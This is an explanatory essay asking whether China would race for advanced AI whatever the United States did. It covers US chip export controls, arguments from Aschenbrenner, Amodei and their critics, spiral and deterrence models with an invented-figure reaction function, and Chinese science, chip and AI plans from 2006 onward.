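# Would China race for advanced AI whatever the United States did?

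## What does it mean to say that China would race anyway?

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Under these rules, sellers need a licence, which officials often refuse. The chips supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models.

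The controls are part of a wider policy, called lead-seeking here, of keeping American AI ahead of China's by speeding up work at home, denying China inputs, or both. Critics say that this policy provokes the race Americans hope to win. Defenders reply that China would race anyway, so American restraint would only hand China the lead. The two sides disagree partly about values and how much risk to tolerate, but also about the factual question of how much of China's AI effort comes from its own long-standing aims and domestic pressures, and how much is a response to what Americans do.

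### The American texts and their defenders

US officials have described the goal of leading in AI in several ways. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that tied advanced computing to national security. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Triolo 2025, The Cairo Review) describes the speech as the groundwork for two years of rules against Chinese chip and AI firms. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this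 race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

The texts describe races with different goals. Sullivan was concerned with the computing base, and the Commission with AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Action Plan measures victory largely by how widely the world adopts American technology, and that several officials connected to the plan doubt that AGI is near.

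Outside government, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument for a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects the first state to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people across most cognitive tasks, to gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. He wants the United States and its allies to lead by about two years so that they could use part of that time for safety work at the critical moment. They could also offer China a deal once it became clear that they would win. They would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety norms and limits on the technology's spread.

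This is a lead-then-share strategy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed another version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Triolo quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, grow quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive until even hostile states decided they were better off accepting the bargain.

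Both proposals depend on a view about China. Aschenbrenner advises Americans to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", but his evidence is mostly about what China could do if it tried. He notes that Chinese firms can make 7-nanometre chips (a few generations behind the best), that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that lax security at American laboratories leaves their methods open to theft. He is more tentative about China's will to compete. He grants that American companies have bet far more on AI than Chinese ones, says he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, and writes that the Party has yet to wake up to AGI.

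Amodei has changed his position on how fast to develop AI much more than his position on China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Yet he repeats that declining to build the technology either forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he adds that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reads the essay the same way. This reasoning requires only that China keep going while Americans slow down, which is a weaker claim than that China is indifferent to what Americans do.

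### The critics

Triolo, an analyst of China's technology policy, argues that the controls and talk of a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else) have produced a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each government fears that the other will gain such a lead first, and acts on that fear. He points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a US-China race could be a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

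Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, writes in a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They see little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find China talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

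The critics are not independent sources, since Rendall and colleagues cite both Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh also does not dismiss the fear behind seeking a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent.

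The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner in 2024 did not think that the Chinese leadership had yet committed itself to AGI, and Rendall and colleagues in 2026 do not think that it obviously has. They disagree about what would lead it to commit. Aschenbrenner expects that seeing AI grow more powerful will be enough, while the critics fear that American conduct will give China the motive.

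### Spirals and deterrence

Political scientists encountered the same disagreement during the Cold War. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis set out two models of how a state responds to a rival's build-up.

The spiral model describes two states that mainly want to be safe. One arms as a precaution. The other, unsure of the first state's intentions, sees this as a threat and arms too. The first state takes that as proof of hostility and arms further. Both end up poorer and less secure, though neither wanted a race. The deterrence model describes a rival that is pursuing its own ambitions and watching for weakness. Concessions encourage such a state to press on, while firmness convinces it that doing so is not worthwhile.

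The two models lead to opposite forecasts for the same American act. If Washington eased its controls and stopped talking about dominance, an analyst who accepts the spiral model would expect China to reduce its effort, perhaps after Beijing had made sure the change was real. An analyst who accepts the deterrence model would expect China to use the opening to catch up. If Washington tightened its policy instead, the first analyst would expect more Chinese effort and the second would expect caution or retreat. Jervis did not think either model fitted every rival. The right model depends on what the rival wants, which is usually disputed.

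The security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes another less safe, drives the spiral. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot easily tell civilian from military uses. The chip controls of October 2022, for example, drew very different interpretations. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that they were aimed at China's military capacity and that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China". An analyst whom Kot quotes thought that they would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". Even proposals for restraint can meet suspicion. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's 2026 essay an attempt to uphold Washington's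 "monopolistic hegemony".

China might be pursuing AI for growth, public services and political control, with little thought of the United States, a possibility that Jervis's two models leave out. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace quoted in Transformer, describes the Communist Party's thinking in roughly these terms. If so, China would continue whether Washington threatened or conciliated it. The claim that "China would develop AI anyway" would then be true, but it would not be evidence that China has the ambitions the deterrence model assumes.

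Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their illustrative scoring, two states that both hold back get 3 points each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state facing these payoffs will race against a restrained rival (4 beats 3) and against a racing one (2 beats 0). In its strict form, "China would race anyway" means that China, like this state, would race whether or not the United States did.

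The conclusion depends on how Chinese leaders rank the outcomes. Suppose they thought racing to AGI alone was so likely to end in disaster that it was worth 2 points instead of 4. Holding back would then be their best reply to American restraint, while racing would still be their best reply to an American race. Their choice would depend on what they expected Washington to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that China is certain to race, and they argue that a state can influence whether its opponent does.

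### What would count as racing

The word "race" has at least four meanings in this debate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

China may be racing for self-sufficiency in chips. This is usually called indigenization, which means replacing foreign technology with technology designed and made in China. A country can want this to protect itself from a supplier that might cut it off, without wanting to overtake that supplier in AI.

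China may be racing for diffusion, the spread of AI through industry, government and daily life. But diffusion has no defined end state, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs one. They say that countries therefore cannot race in gross domestic product. The same is true of the number of factories that use AI, although countries can compete to sell the systems those factories use.

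Racing may mean seeking parity between Chinese models and the best American ones. A firm might want parity because customers prefer better products. A government might want it to avoid depending on foreign models.

Racing may also mean trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the phrase "racing to AGI" for this case. They say a state is racing if its main motive in its conduct on frontier AI is to get there before others. A Chinese company that matches last year's American model at a lower price is not racing to AGI by this definition, however fast it works.

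People often switch between these meanings in public argument. One person may defend seeking a lead by citing China's spending on chip factories, and another may criticize it by citing the cautious treatment of AGI in Chinese plans. Both can be right, because they are describing different races. Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year lead rests specifically on the danger that China will reach superintelligence first. Proof that China wants its own chips, or wants AI in every hospital, would not establish that danger, although achieving either goal would make a later push for superintelligence easier.

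### What China might be reacting to

"American actions" can also mean several things. Kot lists rival dates for the start of the AI competition, and each suggests a different cause. Some observers date it to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Chinese technology firms scrambled to produce alternatives, which suggests a reaction to American progress itself. Others date it to about 2014 and the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to widen America's technological edge over Russia and China, which makes American military programmes the stimulus. Kot begins his own account with an escalation on 7 October 2022, the date of the chip controls, although he traces the underlying tension to the 1990s. In that case, the stimulus is the denial of chips. Race rhetoric is another possible stimulus, such as President Trump's declaration in September 2026, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that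 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The chip controls and ChatGPT arrived less than two months apart. If Chinese firms and officials put more into AI in 2023, the timing alone cannot show whether they were responding to the threat from the controls or trying to copy ChatGPT's success.

The distinction matters because a government can change some of these stimuli more easily than others. Washington could soften its language, license more chip sales or cancel a weapons programme while American companies went on training models at the same speed. It could not remove the stimulus of American progress without slowing American AI. When Aschenbrenner explains why the Communist Party will wake up, he lists leaps in capability, soaring revenue, trillion-dollar computing clusters and the first automation of software engineers. These are all forms of American progress, so he is forecasting a reaction to it.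 His forecast supports the claim that China would race whatever Washington said about China or refused to sell it, but not the claim that China would race if American AI stood still.

Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that American rhetoric could alter Chinese policy by weakening the advocates of guardrails. But it is one person's opinion, and it doesn't show how large the effect might be.

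### A simple reaction function

A little algebra helps to keep the claims apart. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, modelled arms races between the world wars with a pair of equations, one for each side. In his scheme a state's armament grows with its rival's strength and with its own standing grievances or ambitions, and the burden of cost holds it back. If one looks only at the level where the growth stops, and chooses convenient units, the equation for one side reduces to

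C = g + kU

Here C is China's AI effort and U is the amount of US lead-seeking. The baseline drive, g, is the effort China would make without US lead-seeking. The strength of China's reaction is k, so kU is the reaction effect, the part of China's effort that US actions cause by changing what China wants to do. Chinese attempts to imitate products that American companies would have built for profit anyway count toward g, while responses to progress that Washington hastened count toward kU.

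The figures below are invented, only to show the logic. In each row, US lead-seeking starts at 200 and falls to 100.

| Invented case | g | k | C when U = 200 | C when U = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly self-driven China | 80 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 |
| Mostly reactive China | 20 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 |
| Opportunistic China | 120 | −0.1 | 100 | 110 |

With U at 200, China's effort is 100 in every row, so an observer who sees only the present cannot tell which China is real. If the United States halves its lead-seeking, the self-driven China cuts its effort by a tenth and the reactive China by two fifths, while the opportunistic China, the rival in the deterrence model, speeds up. That is why even a long list of China's chip factories, laboratories and budgets cannot settle the dispute. The useful evidence comes from times when US policy was different: before the restrictions began, when they tightened,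 and when they eased.

Such comparisons can mislead because the baseline drive, g, may change at the same time as American policy. A slowing economy or new enthusiasm among investors could raise or lower it. The reaction may also be hard to reverse. A government that has built a chip industry for fear of being cut off will not close it when the licences return, so if Chinese effort did not fall after an American concession, that would not prove that the earlier pressure had no effect. And k may differ between stimuli and between kinds of race. Denying China chips might greatly strengthen its drive for self-sufficiency but barely affect its interest in superintelligence.

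Richardson gave each side an equation because each reacts to the other. Kot's history of American policy describes the American reaction. The US government moved from screening individual buyers to restricting whole categories of technology for China as it found Chinese civilian and military industry harder to tell apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that US lead-seeking equals 150 plus half of China's effort. With China's effort at 100, this gives the same 200 as before. If Washington then cuts its own starting figure from 150 to 50, the reactive China's effort settles at 50 and American lead-seeking at 75, because each side's reduction leads the other to reduce further. With the self-driven China, the figures settle at about 89 and 95. The feedback that raises both sides' efforts can also lower them, but only where k is sizeable.

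### Effort and capacity

C measures how hard China tries, not what it achieves. US actions also affect what China is able to do, for instance by leaving its developers with too few chips to train many large models. This capacity effect can work against the reaction effect. Suppose new controls raise Chinese effort from 100 to 120 but cut the output from each unit of effort to 0.6 of its previous level. Total output then falls from 100 to 72. Counting only large models would wrongly suggest that China had lost interest, and counting only subsidies would wrongly suggest that the controls had failed.

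Many of the strongest statements for export controls concern only China's capacity. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an analysis that puts the total compute from chips made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the matter. The figures compare two suppliers, not two countries, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories get compute through smuggling and foreign data centres. Even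 if the figures are exact, they don't show what China's motives are.

Triolo's complaint is of the other kind. He believes that the controls have spurred China's chip industry, and he expects the shortage to ease as domestic supply grows. His claim and Chhabra's can both be true, because the controls may slow China this year but leave it more determined and better equipped in ten years. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how soon one expects AI to become decisive, which is one reason people who expect AGI within a few years tend to favour the controls.

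### How much is "anyway"?

Strictly, "China would race regardless" means that k is zero. None of the main disputants holds quite that view. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to respond to what it sees in American laboratories, and the critics do not suggest that China would give up AI if left alone. The two sides disagree about how large the baseline drive and the reaction are, and intermediate answers are possible. In the invented figures, the baseline supplies 80 per cent of the self-driven China's effort and 20 per cent of the reactive China's. Most people would say that the self-driven China "would race anyway", but the phrase would have no clear meaning if the true figure were 50 or 60 per cent.

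For policy, the share matters less than the level of effort that would remain. Suppose the United States could safely slow down as long as China's effort stayed below 70. Halving lead-seeking would then be a reasonable bet against the reactive China, whose effort would drop to 60, but a bad bet against the self-driven China, whose effort would be 90. If the safe level were 95, halving it would be acceptable against either. The safe level depends on which of the four races is in question. The United States can tolerate China making its own chips and putting AI in its factories at nearly any speed, but it has much less room for error if China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

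## What did China want from AI and chips before US restrictions?

In 2018 the United States briefly barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. Export controls on chips followed in October 2022. Chinese officials' plans from before 2018 are therefore the best available evidence of what China would have pursued without these restrictions. The evidence is imperfect because the United States was already refusing China some technology, mostly with possible military uses, but most Chinese companies could still buy any chip they could afford.

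### The 2006 science plan

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a fifteen-year plan for science and technology. Its main targets for 2020 were to spend more than 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on research and to limit reliance on foreign technology to no more than 30 per cent, according to *China maps out plan for science development* (2006) by Xinhua, the state news agency. China was to become a world power in science and technology by the middle of the century. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) puts research spending in 2005 at 1.34 per cent of GDP and notes that dependence on foreign technology had grown steadily for twenty years.

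The guiding idea was *zizhu chuangxin*, usually translated as "indigenous innovation". The official English text of the State Council's *National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)* defines it loosely, to cover original invention, new combinations of existing technologies, and the improvement of imported ones. The program credits imports with raising the level of Chinese industry, although some observers feared a return to the Maoist years, when Chinese research had little contact with the outside world. The program also warns that a country that buys technology without learning from it falls further behind, and that in areas critical to the economy and security "core technologies cannot be purchased".

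China had several motives for this. It had offered foreign companies access to its market in return for technology, but according to Cao and colleagues its leaders had concluded that the owners of patents and technical standards kept most of the profit. China also lacked technology it needed to deal with pollution and shortages of energy and water, and its scientists were publishing many papers that few people cited. The armed forces depended on imports too, and export restrictions, "above all from the US", covered the more sophisticated technology with both civilian and military uses. US restrictions were therefore already one of several motives twelve years before the ZTE case.

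In 2006, the drive for self-reliance came mainly from the Chinese state and its scientists. Some economists wanted to keep encouraging multinational companies to transfer technology, which they thought was the cheapest way to upgrade. Most scientists and engineers replied that foreign firms would no longer hand over anything advanced, and Cao and colleagues judge that the scientists and engineers won the argument. Companies were less enthusiastic. One survey found that three quarters of Chinese industrial enterprises employed nobody to do research. China Research Center's *Stunning development* suggests that cutting dependence on foreign technology may have been "more of a political slogan than a practical objective", since firms looking after their own interests were less likely to risk relying on domestic know-how.

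Chips had a prominent place in the programme. One of its 13 engineering "megaprojects", which the government chose and paid for, covered core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software. AI had no heading of its own, and the closest items among the frontier technologies were intelligent sensing and intelligent service robots.

### The chip fund and Made in China 2025

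The Chinese state had been paying for chip factories since the 1990s, with modest results. In 2013 the country spent about $230 billion on imported chips, more than it spent on crude oil. In June 2014 the government issued guidelines that called for mass production at 16 or 14 nanometres by 2020, and for the main parts of the supply chain to reach advanced international levels by 2030. That September it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to buy shares in chip companies. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan, or more than $20 billion, mainly from the finance ministry and state-owned companies.

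The 2014 fund shows that China wanted its own chip industry before the United States threatened to cut it off, but it provides little evidence about China's AI ambitions. Most of its money went into chip manufacturing, including memory chips, when such chips went mainly into phones and computers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer reads too much into the fund by citing it as evidence that China's leaders have been "all-in on AI" for a decade.

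Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in May 2015, extended the same thinking to ten industries, from information technology and robots to aircraft and medicines. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The 70 per cent target applied to manufacturing in general, though commentators often quote it as a target for chips. The plan drew heavily on Industrie 4.0, a German programme for digitizing factories. AI appeared in it mainly as a tool of "intelligent manufacturing".

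The domestic-content targets alarmed foreign governments because any market share Chinese firms gained would come at the expense of other countries' exports. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative used Made in China 2025 as one of the main pieces of evidence in its case for tariffs on China. China's plan for self-reliance therefore helped bring about the US measures that later made self-reliance more urgent.

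### The 2017 AI plan

The first comprehensive national plan for AI came in July 2017. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* set out three stages, with these targets in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a Stanford-hosted project on Chinese technology policy:

| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
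| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. To meet these figures, the core industry would have to grow by about 21 per cent a year between 2020 and 2030. The planners expected related industries, which would use or supply AI, to be about ten times as large, so most of the goal, by value, was to spread AI through the wider economy.

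The State Council's 2017 AI plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) did not make clear what "leading the world" would mean. English-language writers most often quote its goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The Chinese word translated as "primary", 主要, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal could be to become *the* primary center or *a* major one. Other passages are plainly competitive, calling for a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of AI technology. But the planners did not name a rival or describe a capability that would decide the competition.

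Their stated reasons were mostly domestic. Growth had slowed, the population was ageing and the environment was under strain. They proposed using AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, elderly care and pollution control. They also wanted it for political control, to detect changes in public mood early and help keep society stable. According to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then a vice minister of science, presented the plan as part of an existing strategy for growth through innovation. In December the industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan whose aims, in DigiChina's *Translation*, include faster development of advanced manufacturing.

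Self-reliance was less central in 2017 than it later became. The planners admitted that China lagged in high-end chips and told agencies to support AI hardware through the chip megaproject of 2006. But they invited foreign companies to open AI laboratories in China, encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign ones, and endorsed open-source software. They evidently expected to catch up while trading with the countries ahead of them.

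The document barely mentions general intelligence. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, which can also mean just "general-purpose AI", occurs once in the Chinese text, in an item on data-driven mathematical models in a box of research topics. The phrase there could mean either "mathematical models of general AI" or "general mathematical models of AI". DigiChina translates it as "common AI data models".

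Some analysts read much more into this phrase. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats it as evidence that the planners had made general intelligence a core research target. It also cites their call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning generalization ordinarily means performing well on data not seen in training. The article later concedes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not mention AGI by name. A passage on hybrid systems, which combine people and machines, supports its case better. There the planners hoped for learning and thinking that would approach or exceed the human level. However, none of the three stages depends on reaching that level, and the planners set no date or budget for it.

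Government spending supports the same conclusion. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate says the government spent only about $300 million on its AI megaproject, which ended up funding dozens of small studies. Official priorities in those years were narrower uses of AI, such as face recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

Defence, by contrast, appears throughout the plan. The plan aimed to integrate AI deeply with the economy, society and national defence, and it listed defence among AI's uses for both 2025 and 2030. A short section on military-civilian integration calls for AI that can support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment, and for civilian researchers to join defence projects. China had therefore publicly stated its military interest in AI five years before the chip controls. But military-civilian integration was one of six groups of tasks,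 and the plan set no target for military superiority.

### Were these plans already reactions?

China's AI ambitions predate the restrictions, but they may still be a response to something the United States did earlier. The 2017 planners wrote that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to plan ahead as well.

The Chinese planners did not name the United States, but the Obama administration had published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third that December. One was a strategic plan for federal research that listed long-term research, shared datasets, technical standards, safety and a trained workforce among its priorities. The Chinese plan includes all of these. Any national AI strategy probably would, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying, but together with the planners' own explanation it makes some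 American influence likely.

Many accounts give more weight to AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind that played Go, a board game that originated in China. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, in May 2017, two months before the plan came out. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science.

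AI was on Beijing's agenda before AlphaGo, which probably made it a higher priority. In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of eleven areas in its "Internet+" campaign to bring the internet into other industries. In May 2016 officials published an AI plan under that campaign, the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Its purpose was to "cultivate new momentum for economic development". Two months later the State Council issued its *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016), which drew directly on the programme of 2006. Private money was also going into AI. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a worldwide enthusiasm for AI that had filled Chinese cities with conferences and start-ups by the time the government acted.

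DeepMind built AlphaGo for its own scientific and commercial reasons and would have done so under almost any US policy, so Chinese attempts to match it count as part of what China would have done without US restrictions.

The disclosures of Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, are harder to classify. From June 2013 he revealed vast American surveillance, including operations against Chinese universities and telecoms companies. In February 2014 Xi Jinping took charge of a new cybersecurity body, and the chip guidelines came out four months later. The disclosures showed how foreign equipment could be used against China, which gave its government good reason to want its own. China was responding to American conduct, but not to an attempt to keep it behind in AI. The disclosures also cannot explain a chip megaproject that had begun seven years earlier.

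The clearest early case of the US denying China chips involved supercomputers. China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest, ran on Intel processors. The US government refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade, and in February 2015 it put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, citing their suspected role in nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer, using processors designed in China.

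Chinese engineers began work on the domestic chip when they could still buy from Intel. In 2011 they had built a smaller supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, on an earlier processor of the same family. American denial later made the domestic chip more urgent and gave it a captive customer.

### The bomb, the satellites and the space station

Critics of US policy often place the chip controls in a longer history. *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* (Liu, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, gives three examples in which, it argues, a refusal led China to build its own technology. China built nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles because its Soviet experts had left. It created BeiDou, its equivalent of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), because of friction over Taiwan in 1996. And it built the Tiangong space station after US law kept it out of the International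 Space Station.

China wanted the bomb before the Soviet Union stopped helping. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard history, by John Lewis and Xue Litai, dates Mao's decision to acquire nuclear weapons to January 1955, more than five years before the Soviet experts left. The science plan to which Cao and colleagues trace China's nuclear and space successes began in 1956, also before the Soviet withdrawal. Soviet advisers helped a great deal in the early years, but in 1959 Moscow went back on a promise to supply a prototype bomb, and the following year it withdrew its experts. Chinese scientists had to finish the work alone and tested a bomb in October 1964.

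Lewis and Xue attribute Mao's decision to build nuclear weapons largely to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. On their account, the threats created the ambition, and the Soviet refusal to help only changed how China pursued it. Critics who worry that talk of a "decisive strategic advantage" will push Beijing towards superintelligence could cite those threats more fairly than the departure of the Soviet experts.

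China also began work on BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, before the alleged loss of GPS in 1996 that supposedly prompted it. The engineer Chen Fangyun proposed such a system in 1983, and the Chinese government dates the start of construction to 1994. Some Chinese military accounts say that missiles went astray in 1996 because they lost the GPS signal. If that is true, it would explain why the armed forces wanted a better system quickly, but not why China had started on one.

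China's plan for a space station came even longer before the US restriction usually linked to it. In September 1992 China's leaders approved a three-stage human spaceflight programme that would end with a station. The restriction, a 2011 law, stops the US space agency NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. Exclusion from the International Space Station may well have made China's leaders keener to build their own, and it left them no other way to have a permanent place in orbit.

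In all three cases, refusal closed off the easier route to something China already wanted. The cases support the narrower claim that denial can strengthen China's efforts to develop its own technology, but they count against the idea that it would otherwise have been content to depend on others. They are also all successes. China has worked for decades on engines for large airliners, yet its C919 entered service in 2023 with imported ones. Including such cases would make denial look like a less reliable way to spur domestic development.

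### How much of the baseline can the early plans reveal?

The period before 2018 shows what China did when the United States was doing little to seek a lead. If even this mild pressure caused some of China's effort, its early plans overstate what it would have done with no pressure. But the effort China would make without US pressure may also have grown since then, as AI became more useful.

In the invented figures used earlier, both the self-driven and the reactive China make 100 units of effort when lead-seeking is at 200. When it is at 50, the self-driven China already makes 85 units and the reactive China only 40. We can therefore help tell them apart by comparing China's early effort with its later effort. By 2015, China had nearly all of its later ambitions for chips, with target dates, market shares and a national fund, but itGave them less money. The fund's third round, $47 billion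 by ChinaTalk's figure, was about twice the size of its first. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes a later shift towards self-reliance in AI policy to tensions with the United States. This suggests that China was already making a large effort to replace foreign technology and increased it in response to the United States, though the bigger budgets could also reflect a richer country and costlier factories.

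The early evidence is even stronger that China would have promoted the widespread use of AI whatever the United States did, because its planners' reasons had little to do with the United States. The planners also wanted China to match the best foreign AI by 2020 and to lead the world by 2030. Foreign examples partly inspired these goals, but China set them before any attempt to deny its companies AI chips.

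There is very little sign that China was trying to reach AGI first. This is weaker evidence against the race narrative than it may seem, because in 2017 hardly any government took AGI seriously. The first of the Obama reports, for example, concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Chinese plans from that time therefore cannot show what Beijing would do once it believed AGI was within reach, which is the situation Aschenbrenner's argument is about.

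## What drives AI investment inside China?

The early plans set goals, but Beijing left much of the spending to provincial and city governments, state-backed funds and private companies. All of them would still have reasons to invest in AI if the United States stopped trying to stay ahead.

### Competition between local governments

The Communist Party promotes mayors and provincial leaders based partly on economic growth and partly on how well they meet Beijing's targets. Most of them move on after a few years, so they favour projects whose results their superiors can see quickly. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, describes the headline goal of the 2017 AI plan as a signal to these officials that Beijing would reward them for promoting AI. Officials responded by buying AI products, subsidizing AI companies and adapting local infrastructure and policies to the technology.

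Scholars disagree about how much economic growth helps an official's career. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no such reward among members of the Party's Central Committee, for whom factional ties mattered more. But even officials who doubt that growth will get them promoted need tax revenue and jobs, and Beijing still holds them to its targets.

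Local governments also copy one another. In December 2023 the national planning agency encouraged them to issue computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill when a company rents compute. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and several other places now issue them, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Chinese cities compete with one another for AI companies, and a city that offers less than its neighbours risks losing companies to them, so one generous offer tends to lead to another.

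Poorer provinces look for other roles in the AI industry. Guizhou, in the mountainous south-west, has no leading AI companies and little AI research, but it has used its cheap hydroelectric power and mild climate to attract more than fifty data centres.

### Government funds

Chinese governments also buy shares in AI companies, usually through guidance funds. A government agency runs each fund and supplies most of its money from taxes and land sales, while state-owned companies and banks contribute much of the rest. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

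The funds' investments are hard to follow because nearly three quarters of the money goes into other funds first. The economists combined two commercial databases of investments with China's register of company shareholders. Starting from 1,863 government funds, they traced shareholdings through as many as four layers, which let them link more than 90 per cent of the money to companies that make goods or provide services.

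The $184 billion estimate is based on a broad definition of an AI firm. A company qualified if its business description in the official register contained any of a list of keywords, which included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning". About 1.4 million Chinese companies met this test, and many probably do little that AI researchers would call AI. The $184 billion is better understood as state investment in a wide range of digital and automation businesses. Most of it also came before the boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

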